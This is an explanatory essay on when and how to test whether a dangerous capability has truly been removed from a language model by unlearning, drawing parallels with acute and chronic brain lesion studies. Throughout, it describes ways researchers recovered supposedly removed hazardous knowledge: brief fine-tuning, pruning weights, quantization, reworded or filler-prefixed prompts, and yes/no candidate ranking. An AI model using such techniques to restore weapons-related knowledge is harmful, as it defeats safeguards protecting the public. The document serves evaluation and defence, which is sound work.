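# When to test whether a capability has been removed from an AI model

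## What a removal claim says and the three times it can be tested

Capability removal means editing a trained AI model so that it can no longer do something, usually something dangerous such as explaining how to make a virus spread more easily. Researchers mostly attempt it on large language models, and they mostly report success as a low score on a test of the unwanted knowledge, taken soon after the edit. Further training can raise that score again, sometimes even when the new training data have nothing to do with the removed subject. The result of a removal test therefore depends on when the evaluator runs it. This matters most for models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can download them and continue training.

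### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that reads text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to transform its input from layer to layer. Training begins with random weights. For each passage in the training data, an algorithm computes a loss, which is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent, and pretraining repeats it over an enormous body of text. Nobody chooses which weights will store a particular fact, such as one about virology. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that each fact is spread over many weights and shares them with other facts,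 so an edit aimed at one fact can damage others.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure run on a smaller, chosen dataset, starting from weights that already work. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to adapt a model to their own documents. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and typically added a thin "wrapper" over them. Most removal methods are a kind of fine-tuning, so they too may hide a capability without removing it.

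The usual safeguard against misuse is to fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. Removal is meant to give stronger protection, since even a jailbroken model can't provide knowledge it lacks. However, *ConceptGuard*, a 2026 benchmark of unlearning, treats unlearning as a candidate solution rather than a settled one.

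### How removal works

Unlearning is further training or weight editing meant to remove chosen knowledge or a chosen capability from a trained model. It usually needs two collections of text: a forget set, whose influence unlearning should remove, and a retain set, on which the model's performance should stay the same. In principle, the best method is to train a new model from scratch without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this is often intractable, so developers often have to approximate it.

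The simplest approximation is gradient ascent. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed negating the training objective, so that each step makes the forget text less probable. But the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier, the gradient does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer, so every further step moves the weights about as far as the one before. Language models suffered what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general performance fell quickly towards zero and the output turned to gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they could find no pattern in when to stop.

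Gradient difference trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set while lowering its loss on the retain set. It does this by minimising $\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps the upward push but lets it fade. It multiplies the gradient for each forget example by

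$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted text, $p_0$ is the probability the original model gave it, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the push fades. At the start $p = p_0$ and $W = 1$, exactly as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, once $p$ has dropped to a ninth of $p_0$, the weight is down to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, and when the task was to forget a tenth of them, NPO with an added retain term was the only method that forgot to a meaningful degree and largely kept general performance. Broad subjects are harder. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, saw plain NPO diverge quickly on hazardous knowledge and had to add the retain term to get a usable model.

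Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network, on its activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. Its loss has two terms. One pulls the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, so that later layers receive noise. The other holds the activations for retain-set text close to what they were in the original model. In the form given by Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, slightly simplified:

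$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the edited model's activation at one chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's, $u$ is the random direction and $c$ sets its length. Dang and colleagues argue that this noise lowers the model's confidence in its next token, causing it to give wrong or nonsensical answers on the forbidden subject. The formula does not require the knowledge to be removed. Łucki and colleagues observed that RMU is highly sensitive to keywords and that, once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, it distorts the activations for all later tokens. This looks more like disruption triggered by certain words than deletion of knowledge.

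These methods are still in use. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares 12 methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU.

Ablation, by contrast, needs no training. The researcher picks parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) or directions in the activations, and switches them off or deletes them. To remove a direction $d$ of length one, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$, which removes only the component along $d$. The hard part is choosing which parts to remove. One method is to score each neuron's importance to the hazardous material and to general questions, then prune the neurons that matter only to the hazardous material.

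Filtering the training data prevents the capability from forming, so there is nothing to remove later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one variant a small classifier then checked some of them. The strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtered models withstood later training on material about biological threats far better than models edited after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

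Filtering also has drawbacks. It has to happen before an expensive training run, it removes knowledge that has legitimate uses, and it depends on labels that are sometimes wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Jones and Anil, 2025) addresses the labelling problem by training the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a designated part of it, which developers can then ablate. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering by interleaving gradient ascent with pretraining on the filtered data, which made medical knowledge, the test case, harder to teach back. Because a filtered model never saw the target material, it can also serve as a reference for how fast a comparable network learns the subject for the first time.

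### WMDP and the chance score

Much of the evidence on removal comes from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology (1,273 questions), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would be a hazard, experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms a component of the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and found that models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is decent support for the proxy as a measure of knowledge, but it does not show that a high-scoring model could help anyone carry out an attack, which takes planning and reasoning that the questions do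 not test.

A model with no information about the answers has a one in four chance of getting each question right, so its expected score is 25%. On 1,273 questions, pure guessing will score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases. Evaluators commonly count whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model cannot lower its score just by refusing to answer. A score far below 25%, like one far above it, would be evidence against removal, because consistently avoiding the right answers requires information about them.

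Li and colleagues' own result is an example of successful removal on this scale. Their method, CUT, is closely related to RMU but steers activations along a "novice minus expert" direction instead of a random one. It lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Papers still present removal in this form. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, supports a new method by reporting lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU's.

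O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that knows no dangerous biology could therefore score well above the 25% expected from chance by using habits it picked up from other tests. For their own measurements, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

### Four claims behind one low score

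Li and colleagues reason that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This infers what a model's weights contain from how it answers questions. They tested the inference by training simple classifiers (linear probes) to read the correct answers off the edited model's activations, and the probes did little better than guessing. Yet Łucki and colleagues later recovered most of the hazardous knowledge in a model edited with RMU by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples. A developer who says a capability is gone may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

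| Claim | Test that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability does not show now | Immediate test | A score above what guessing and test-taking habits can produce |
| It will not return through ordinary further training | Test after benign fine-tuning | A clear rise after training on unrelated data |
| Restoring it on purpose is costly | Test after adaptation, within a stated budget | A return to near the original score on a small budget |
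| The information is no longer in the weights | No single test; later tests can refute it | Recovery through data that could not have taught the material |

A claim in the table does not always include the ones before it. Unrelated data cannot restore information that is gone from the weights, so a clear recovery after benign fine-tuning counts against the claim about the weights as well. But information can be absent from the weights and still be easy to restore, because a capable model that has never been trained on a subject may learn it quickly from a few good documents. Information can also be hard to restore even though it is still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that some methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune. Their standard for removal is strict, requiring that the edited weights carry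 no trace of which answer was true. Shankar and colleagues use a similarly demanding standard, equivalence to a model trained without the forget set, and conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed meets it.

The claim a developer needs depends on who can do what to the model. If the model stays on the company's servers and customers can only query it, "does not show now" may be nearly enough, provided the testers prompted the model as hard as an attacker would. If customers can fine-tune it on their own data, the claim about ordinary further training also matters. Once the weights are public, the most important claim is about how hard it is to restore the capability deliberately.

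### The three test times and the recovered share

An immediate test examines the edited model before any further training. It can be a plain run of the WMDP benchmark or a determined attempt to elicit the capability with jailbreaks. Both count as immediate tests because neither changes the model's weights.

Benign fine-tuning is further training that neither contains the target material nor aims at the target capability. Adaptation is further training whose data or aim is the target capability. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two by running the same fine-tuning procedure once on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once on WMDP's biology forget set. Training on a closely related subject, such as general biology without the hazardous material, still counts as benign, although a rise in the capability afterwards is harder to interpret than a rise after training on, say, film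 reviews. Any result from these tests needs to be reported with the budget the tester allowed, including examples, training steps, compute and tuning effort, because a finding that the capability did not return means little without that information.

To compare results across models, it helps to express a later score as a share of what the edit took away:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after further training} - \text{edited score}}{\text{original score} - \text{edited score}}$$

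Suppose a model scores 65% on WMDP's biology questions before the edit, 27% immediately after it and 46% after benign fine-tuning. The edit lowered the score by 38 points and the fine-tuning restored 19 of them, so the recovered share is 19/38, or 50%.

The recovered share is less reliable when the edit removed little. In Li and colleagues' experiment, CUT took 36.2 points off Zephyr-7B's biology score but only 18 off its cybersecurity score, so a chance variation of three points in the later score shifts the recovered share by about 8 percentage points for biology and 17 for cybersecurity. The recovered share also differs from the "recovery rate" of Deeb and Roger, who divide the retrained edited model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining. If the original model in the invented example stayed at 65%, its recovery rate would be 71%, and an edited model that stayed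 at 27% would still have a rate of 42%. Despite its name, the recovered share counts every point gained, whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it again.

In these tests, "later" means after more updates or some other change to the model, because an edited model left on a disk for a year will give the same results as on the day of the edit. Ataee and Triantafillou list quantization, a routine way to save memory by storing weights at lower numerical precision, among the things that can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. Ablation can also restore it. When Łucki and colleagues pruned the 0.9% of weights that they identified as responsible for RMU's effect, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 54.0% without any training.

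## Early and late testing in brain lesion research

Neuroscientists have dealt with a similar timing problem for more than a century. To find out what a part of the brain does, they damage it or switch it off and test which abilities suffer. The result often depends on when they test. An animal may lose a skill on the day of the damage and regain it within a week, although the damaged tissue never regrows. A few experiments also distinguish skills that returned on their own from skills the animal relearned, and evaluators of edited models need to make the same distinction.

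A lesion is lasting damage to brain tissue, whether from a stroke, an accident or surgery. An acute test takes place soon after the damage and a chronic test long after it. Researchers can also silence an area temporarily by injecting a drug, cooling the tissue or shining light on neurons genetically altered to respond to it (optogenetics). Silencing seldom lasts more than a few hours, so tests that use it are nearly always acute.

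### The phases of stroke recovery

Stroke research has an explicit timetable. Bernhardt, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *Agreed definitions and a shared vision for new standards in stroke recovery*, noted that researchers often used "acute" and "chronic" without defining them. Their expert group, the Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable, agreed on five phases. A 2025 review, *Genomics of stroke recovery and outcome*, gives the limits:

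| Phase | Time since the stroke |
|---|---|
| Hyperacute | 0 to 24 hours |
| Acute | 1 to 7 days |
| Early subacute | 7 days to 3 months |
| Late subacute | 3 to 6 months |
| Chronic | More than 6 months |

The limits follow the usual course of recovery. According to *Recovery from stroke*, a 2020 review, patients improve most in the first few weeks, often level off after about three months, and usually make little further spontaneous recovery after six months. Training can still help later, especially with language. The review also warns against dividing a continuous process into clear-cut steps.

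Bernhardt and colleagues recommend that every study report the time since the stroke. They also distinguish true recovery, in which a patient regains the normal way of doing something, from compensation, in which the patient achieves the same goal in a new way. For example, a patient who can no longer straighten an elbow may still reach a cup by leaning forward. A test that records only whether the hand reached the cup will give this patient the same score as one who has truly recovered.

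Most patients take these tests late. Bell and Bultitude explain in *Methods matter* (2018) that people in the first days after a stroke are often drowsy or have other injuries, and prefer to see their families. By the time researchers test them, the brain may have reorganised enough to hide what the damaged area used to do.

### Diaschisis

Early tests can mislead too, because damage to one area may disturb healthy areas that used to receive its signals. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this diaschisis. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, list the four parts of his fullest definition, from 1914: a local lesion, a loss of excitability in a distant area, an interrupted connection between the two, and an effect that fades with time. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, von Monakow thought recovery was passive, with function returning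 as the diaschisis wore off.

The evidence that diaschisis matters to patients is mixed. Carrera and Tononi describe a patient with a stroke deep in the brain, in the thalamus, who had severe amnesia and reduced glucose use in a distant, undamaged part of the cortex. But they also describe a common pattern in which a stroke on one side of the brain lowers metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, and nobody has tied that drop to a definite symptom. Early imaging studies found no relation between the fading of such remote changes and patients' improvement. Diaschisis also doesn't always fade as expected, since *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* notes reports of it at chronic stages. A drop in activity far from the damage is therefore weak evidence on its own, and a convincing experiment has to follow the distant area and the behaviour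 together.

### Skills that silencing disrupts and lesions spare

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, did this in zebra finches after finding the same puzzle in finches and rats. In each species, they briefly silenced an area that an animal can lose permanently without losing the skill in question.

Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat solves this task with its own precise sequence of paw movements, so researchers can see whether it is using its old skill or a substitute. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into the motor cortex opposite the preferred paw in five trained rats. On alternate days they injected saline as a control. An hour and a half after a muscimol injection, the rats produced far fewer correctly timed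 presses, and their paw movements lost their usual form.

In an earlier study by the same laboratory, rats with permanent lesions of motor cortex performed the skill when they were first given the lever again, 5 to 10 days after surgery. Muscimol impaired the skill more than these lesions did, although it probably reached a smaller region. In one rat that underwent both procedures, even a weak dose of muscimol disrupted the skill, but ten days after a lesion the rat pressed the lever as it had before. In five other rats, the researchers stimulated motor cortex with light at the moment of the first press. This also disrupted the skill, although the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

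In the finches, Otchy and colleagues targeted Nif, a small area that sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds given muscimol in Nif on both sides typically sang within 20 minutes, and their song resembled the babbling of young birds that have not yet learned a song, or of adults without a working HVC. To check whether the drug had caused this by leaking into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose slightly above Nif and closer to HVC, and the song stayed normal. Five birds with permanent lesions of Nif on both sides did not sing on the first day. When they started again two days after surgery, they sang much as before.

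To see what happened in between, the researchers put a stimulating electrode in Nif and recording electrodes in HVC on the same side, then destroyed Nif with an electric current while the bird was free to move. They tried this in 11 birds and analysed the four that had lost more than 80% of Nif on that side. HVC's spontaneous activity fell sharply at once, then returned with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the return was exponential, roughly 37% of the shortfall remained after 3.4 hours and 5% after ten. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the song was reliably back in its old form. The pattern of HVC activity during song took a little longer to recover, and by the third day it differed from the original by no more than such recordings normally drift.

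Across all the birds, including those whose lesions had largely missed Nif, HVC kept less of its normal song activity when the current had destroyed more of Nif, with correlations of about −0.9. This fits a loss of input from Nif much better than a general effect of the procedure, such as the current itself disturbing HVC.

### How a circuit can recover without practice

Otchy and colleagues explain the recovery by homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to bring their own activity back to its usual level. They simulated HVC as a chain of 80 groups of 15 neurons, in which each group excites the next, so that a wave of firing runs down the chain and times the song. In simplified form, the voltage $V$ of each neuron follows

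$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L\,(V - V_L) + I_{\text{chain}} + I_{\text{Nif}} + \text{noise}$$

and the neuron fires when $V$ reaches a threshold. $C$ is the neuron's capacity to store charge, $g_L$ measures how easily charge leaks out, $V_L$ is the voltage at which the leak stops, and the two $I$ terms are the inputs from the previous group and from Nif. A steady input raises the voltage by $I/g_L$. With the model's values, 97 nanoamperes and 0.1 millisiemens per square centimetre, the average Nif input is worth about one millivolt.

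Without that millivolt, many neurons failed to reach threshold, and the wave slowed down and often died before the end of the chain. Each simulated neuron then adjusted its threshold to restore its own firing, and after several thousand simulated songs the wave again ran quickly to the end. Adjusting the strength of the neurons' connections also worked. The rule contains no reward and no copy of the correct song, so the song returns as a by-product of each neuron regulating itself.

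As the model predicts, the birds' songs broke off early and ran slowly after the lesion, then returned to normal. This is fair support for the model, though Otchy and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms.

The strongest part of their argument is that they controlled for practice. Recovery after a lesion is usually attributed to the animal learning to compensate for the damage. This is almost impossible to rule out for walking or seeing, which an animal practises all day, but a rat can't practise its lever timing without a lever. The lesioned rats had no lever until their first test, and the finches with lesions on both sides did not sing until the second day. Both groups showed their old, individual patterns straight away, so relearning is unlikely to explain their recovery. Otchy and colleagues also tested rats under muscimol for only ten minutes, to keep them from learning to cope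 with the drug.

The control for practice is stricter in some animals than in others. The paper's average for lesioned rats includes sessions from the second week of training after surgery, when the rats were practising again. The four birds with electrodes sang within hours of the lesion, so they practised while HVC was recovering. Recordings from these birds link the return of song to the return of HVC activity, but the evidence that practice was unnecessary comes from the other animals.

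Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. They call an area instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. By these definitions Nif is permissive for adult song, but an acute test alone would have made it look instructive.

### When late tests hide a real loss

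The opposite error is to test late, find the ability intact and conclude that the damaged area never mattered. Bell and Bultitude's main example is the control of rapid eye movements in monkeys. The frontal eye field, at the front of the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, each connect to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Destroying either one alone causes a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Someone who made only single lesions and waited to test would conclude that neither area was needed.

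A temporary version of the experiment gave a different result. Researchers silenced the superior colliculus with a local anaesthetic and stimulated the frontal eye field electrically. If the two routes were independent, the eyes should have moved as usual, but they moved in only about half of the cases, and landed inconsistently when they did. Bell and Bultitude infer that the surviving route can take over, but only after a delay. The sudden loss of one input could also have disrupted the brainstem circuits, much like the disturbance in HVC, so the result doesn't show how much of the delay is due to reorganisation.

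The retrosplenial cortex, which contributes to spatial memory, raises the same difficulty. *The retrosplenial cortex and long-term spatial memory* (Milczarek and Vann, 2020) reports that deficits after lesions there are often mild or disappear with continued training. When rats have to alternate between the arms of a maze, those with lesions fail only if cues inside and outside the maze conflict, while those whose retrosplenial cortex is temporarily silenced with muscimol fail even the standard version. Milczarek and Vann suspect that compensation hides the area's role in lesioned animals, but they concede that the effects of silencing may mostly reflect interference across a network. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the area, and behavioural scores alone are not enough to establish which is right.

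Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tried to decide such a case by changing how often they silenced a brain area. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex on about a third of trials, which severely impaired detection. Then they silenced it throughout every session for six days. On the first of those days, the mice had largely recovered even though the area was still silenced. When the researchers went back to silencing it on a third of trials, the deficit returned.

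If homeostasis elsewhere in the brain had made the visual cortex unnecessary, the mice should have coped in the last stage, but they didn't. Nor did they start each fully suppressed session badly and then improve, as they should have if the adjustment had worn off between sessions, when the cortex was working normally. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex and can switch to another route when it is unavailable for long enough. Their mice practised throughout, unlike the lesioned rats of Otchy and colleagues, so the switch may well have depended on experience. Recovery did depend on experience in another experiment that Quintana and colleagues cite, in which animals with lesions of the cortical area for whisker touch recovered within about two days.

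Recovery can also take much longer. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) used a virus to deliver a toxin that permanently stops inhibitory neurons in HVC from signalling. The finches sang normally for the first day or two, presumably because the toxin took time to build up, so a test on the first day would have missed the damage. The song began to degrade between days 2 and 5, and by day 10 it bore no resemblance to the original. Structure reappeared around days 40 to 50, and by about day 70 the song was very close to what it had been. HVC's night-time activity was still well below that of control birds, and some slow rhythms remained abnormally strong. A behaviour can therefore return almost exactly while the circuit producing it works differently from before. The birds kept singing throughout, so this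 experiment can't show whether practice was necessary for recovery.

### The dispute over motor cortex

The meaning of the rats' recovery depends on a much older argument, which *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) traces to a congress in London in 1881. Friedrich Goltz presented a dog that could still walk and avoid obstacles after large lesions of the cortex, and David Ferrier presented a monkey paralysed on one side by a much smaller lesion of motor cortex. Ferrier's view prevailed, and electrical stimulation and recordings have since linked motor cortex to almost every kind of movement.

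Part of the disagreement is about differences between species. In humans and monkeys, some fibres from motor cortex run directly to the spinal neurons that control the muscles, and a stroke in motor cortex usually causes lasting weakness. Rats lack this direct link and can still make most of their movements without motor cortex, though their grasp suffers. Otchy and colleagues cite evidence that rats need motor cortex to learn the lever skill, even if they can perform it without motor cortex afterwards.

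Lopes and colleagues looked for a loss that ordinary tests had missed. They trained rats to cross an obstacle course, then made the obstacles collapse unexpectedly. Rats with motor cortex lesions did as well as intact rats on many measures when the course was familiar, but were clearly impaired when the obstacles collapsed. Lopes and colleagues propose that motor cortex makes movement robust to surprises that demand a fast response. If they are right, earlier researchers who found no deficit had chosen the wrong task, and testing sooner or later would not have helped.

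### What carries over to edited models

Editing a language model can also disturb its healthy parts. An RMU edit feeds noise to the later layers, which may be as capable as before but unable to work with their input, much like HVC without Nif. Łucki and colleagues achieved partial recovery by pruning fewer than 1% of an RMU model's weights, which is some evidence for this explanation.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found that a single deletion can be misleading even in a tiny network. Their network played the arcade game Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random play. Deleting one particular neuron with all its 11 connections made little difference. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, probably because the neuron stayed in place and sent faulty signals to the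 rest of the network. They also found a few pairs of deletions in which the second restored what the first had disrupted, as sometimes happens with brain lesions. The weights were fixed throughout, so this restoration did not come from healing or learning.

Artificial neural networks can compensate for damage, as brains do. Some make up for part of an ablation immediately, without training, and further training may strengthen other routes to the same answer. Compensation is a problem for neuroscientists because it hides what the missing part used to do. If a developer has claimed that a capability is gone, compensation means the removal failed, whichever part of the network now produces the answers.

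Withholding the lever corresponds to keeping the target material out of benign fine-tuning. A large collection of general text is likely to include some biology, which gives the model incidental practice, just as life in a cage gives an animal practice at walking. The evaluator therefore has to screen the data before calling it benign. The test itself teaches the model nothing lasting if its weights stay fixed. In animal studies, by contrast, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) warn in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that rewarding correct answers while a brain area is silent can teach the animals to do without it.

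Sham controls transfer almost unchanged:

| Control in the animal experiments | Explanation it guards against | Possible counterpart for an edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Saline in place of the drug | The injection itself caused the deficit | The same unlearning procedure with a harmless subject as the forget set |
| The drug injected just above Nif | The drug acted on a neighbouring area | Ablation of equally many parts, chosen at random from the same layers |
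| A lesion of the touch cortex in mice doing a visual task | Any surgery of this kind impairs the animal | An equally large edit aimed at an unrelated capability |
| Recordings from the same birds in the days before the lesion | The measurement drifts anyway | The original model given the same further training |

The touch cortex lesion is from Quintana and colleagues, who found that it impaired vision far less than a visual cortex lesion did. The last row matters because fine-tuning can change a test score for reasons unrelated to the edit. A three-point gain in the edited model is poor evidence of recovery if the original model also gains three points.

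Comparing two methods aimed at the same target is also useful. Bell and Bultitude describe monkeys that had trouble relearning which objects brought a reward after surgeons removed their orbitofrontal cortex by suction. Other monkeys, in which a toxin had killed the neurons there but spared the nerve fibres running past, did not have this trouble. A small suction cut through the fibres reproduced the problem. If only one of two methods for editing a model lowers the score, or only one also harms general ability, the evaluator has reason to suspect a side effect of the method.

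### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that a model with frozen weights does not recover on its own. HVC returned to normal in days without help from the experimenters, but an edited model stays in the acute phase until someone changes it, so waiting 3.4 hours or six months to test it makes no difference. Further training also changes a model according to the training data, while a neuron in HVC regulates its own firing. HVC's recovery therefore gives no reason to expect that unrelated training will restore a capability, and only experiments on models can establish whether it does.

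Removal tests are easier than lesion studies because models can be copied. The rat that received muscimol and later a lesion had to undergo them in that order, with any lasting effects of the first still present during the second. An evaluator can make identical copies of an edited model, test one immediately, give another benign fine-tuning and subject a third to adaptation, with no carry-over between them. The original model also remains available for comparison. But copies are not independent subjects. If five rats all lose a skill, the result probably applies to other rats too. Testing a hundred copies of one edited model can show how much the outcome varies with further training, but to find out whether the same method would work on another model, or even on a second run, the developer has to repeat the edit.

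Researchers also choose lesions and model edits differently. A surgeon removes a defined area of the brain and then finds out what the animal can't do. An unlearning algorithm changes weights throughout a network until the unwanted answers become unlikely, and developers often tune it on the same kind of test they later report. A low score right after the edit is therefore partly the result of optimizing for a low score, which makes it weaker evidence than an unexpected deficit in a rat.

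Finally, most lesion studies are designed to find out what a part of the brain contributes, while a removal test is meant to show whether the whole system can still do something. Otchy and colleagues were studying the role of Nif, so once the birds' song came back, they could set aside its disruption just after the lesion as a side effect. If a capability returns in an edited model, that counts against the developer's claim to have removed it.

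## Testing immediately after the edit

A test run immediately after the edit can show that a capability remains, but it can't confirm that the capability is gone. A low score shows only that the test's questions, as they were asked, did not elicit the capability. That score is stronger evidence of removal if the evaluator tried many ways to elicit the capability and the model's other capabilities still work.

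The evaluator asks the original and edited models the same questions, which should not have been used in the unlearning. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found that benchmarks for models that read images as well as text often break this rule by scoring an edit on the examples used to make it. They collected pictures of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and kept twice as many examples for testing as for unlearning. In a typical case, the edited model did worse on the training examples it was meant to forget than on new examples of the same concepts, and better on the training examples it was meant to retain than on new ones. Scoring on the training examples therefore made the edit look more thorough and less harmful than it was.

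### Asking in more than one format

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested whether existing methods could remove a capability from a model with public weights, withstand attacks and leave related skills intact. They used harmless capabilities, such as geography and Perl programming, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

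In one experiment, they trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, such as the capital of Canada, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone stripped the refusals away. Both versions refused all 159 test questions. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, suggest candidates, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the edited model whether each candidate $c$ was the right answer, yes or no, and picked the one with the highest value of

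$$\log p(\text{Yes} \mid c) - \log p(\text{No} \mid c).$$

When the right answer was among the candidates, this method picked it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the original model.

The 90.8% excludes facts for which the small model never suggested the right answer. Over all 159 facts, the edited models scored 83.7%. The small model's own majority answer was right for 85.2%, so an attacker would have gained nothing from the edited models. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the facts while designing the experiment. But the edited models judged each candidate separately, and a model that did not know Canada's capital should have had trouble telling Ottawa from Toronto, so the result is decent evidence that the knowledge was still there. The evidence would be stronger with a score on the same lists from a reference model that had never learned the facts.

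Proud and Fram found a similar split when they tried 24 RMU edits on geography. In the deepest edits, at layer 27, the right answer ranked first among possible completions for only 47% to 60% of the facts. But when candidates were ranked by the probability of "Yes", the right answer ranked first for every fact tested, in all eight runs. All 24 edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

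Producing an answer may be easier to disrupt than recognising one. Proud and Fram also took a model trained to refuse questions about film directors and applied decoy direction optimization, a defence meant to mislead anyone who tries to ablate the direction behind the refusals. Their ablation worked anyway, but afterwards the five defended models named the right director for only 0% to 46.4% of 416 test questions, compared with 56.5% to 61.1% for undefended models. But when given four names, the defended models ranked the right one first for 94% to 99% of facts. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two tests used different facts and the researchers had selected attacks that kept recognition at 90% or more.

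Rewording a question can affect the result as much as changing the kind of answer required. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested models edited with eight methods on WMDP's biology questions. They rephrased the questions as poems or conversations, translated them, or added irrelevant text in front. One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%. Adding Hindi filler text before the question raised it to 57.3%. No other method showed a comparable rebound.

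RMU did well in that study, though its score of about 30% combines two kinds of output. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers consisted of a letter from A to D, and those were right about 40% of the time. Jang and colleagues credited every other output with 25%, the score for guessing, which gives roughly 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25 = 31% overall. The scores were much the same when the researchers took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability, and linear probes found no useful information in the activations. Both results are evidence against the model knowing the remaining answers but failing to print a letter. RMU may disturb some questions less than others, so that the model is more likely both to answer them with a valid letter and to get them right. Evaluators should report the share of valid answers next to the accuracy, because the overall figure doesn't show this difference.

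An evaluator testing a model that reads images also has to ask questions with and without pictures. After Chew and colleagues edited Qwen3-VL-8B with RMU, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten concepts fell from 88.82% to 2.48%. When the questions named the concepts in words, accuracy fell only from 86.32% to 83.91%. The model still had the knowledge but could no longer connect the pictures to it.

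Proud and Fram therefore require the highest score across all formats, not the average, to stay below the chosen threshold. That is the right standard for a safety claim, since an attacker will use whichever format works, but it needs an allowance for luck. If a model that knows nothing takes a test in 20 independent formats, there is about a 40% chance that at least one score lands above the range that covers 95% of scores from guessing. Rewordings of the same questions are not independent, so the risk is probably smaller, but the evaluator should still repeat the highest-scoring format on fresh questions before calling the claim refuted.

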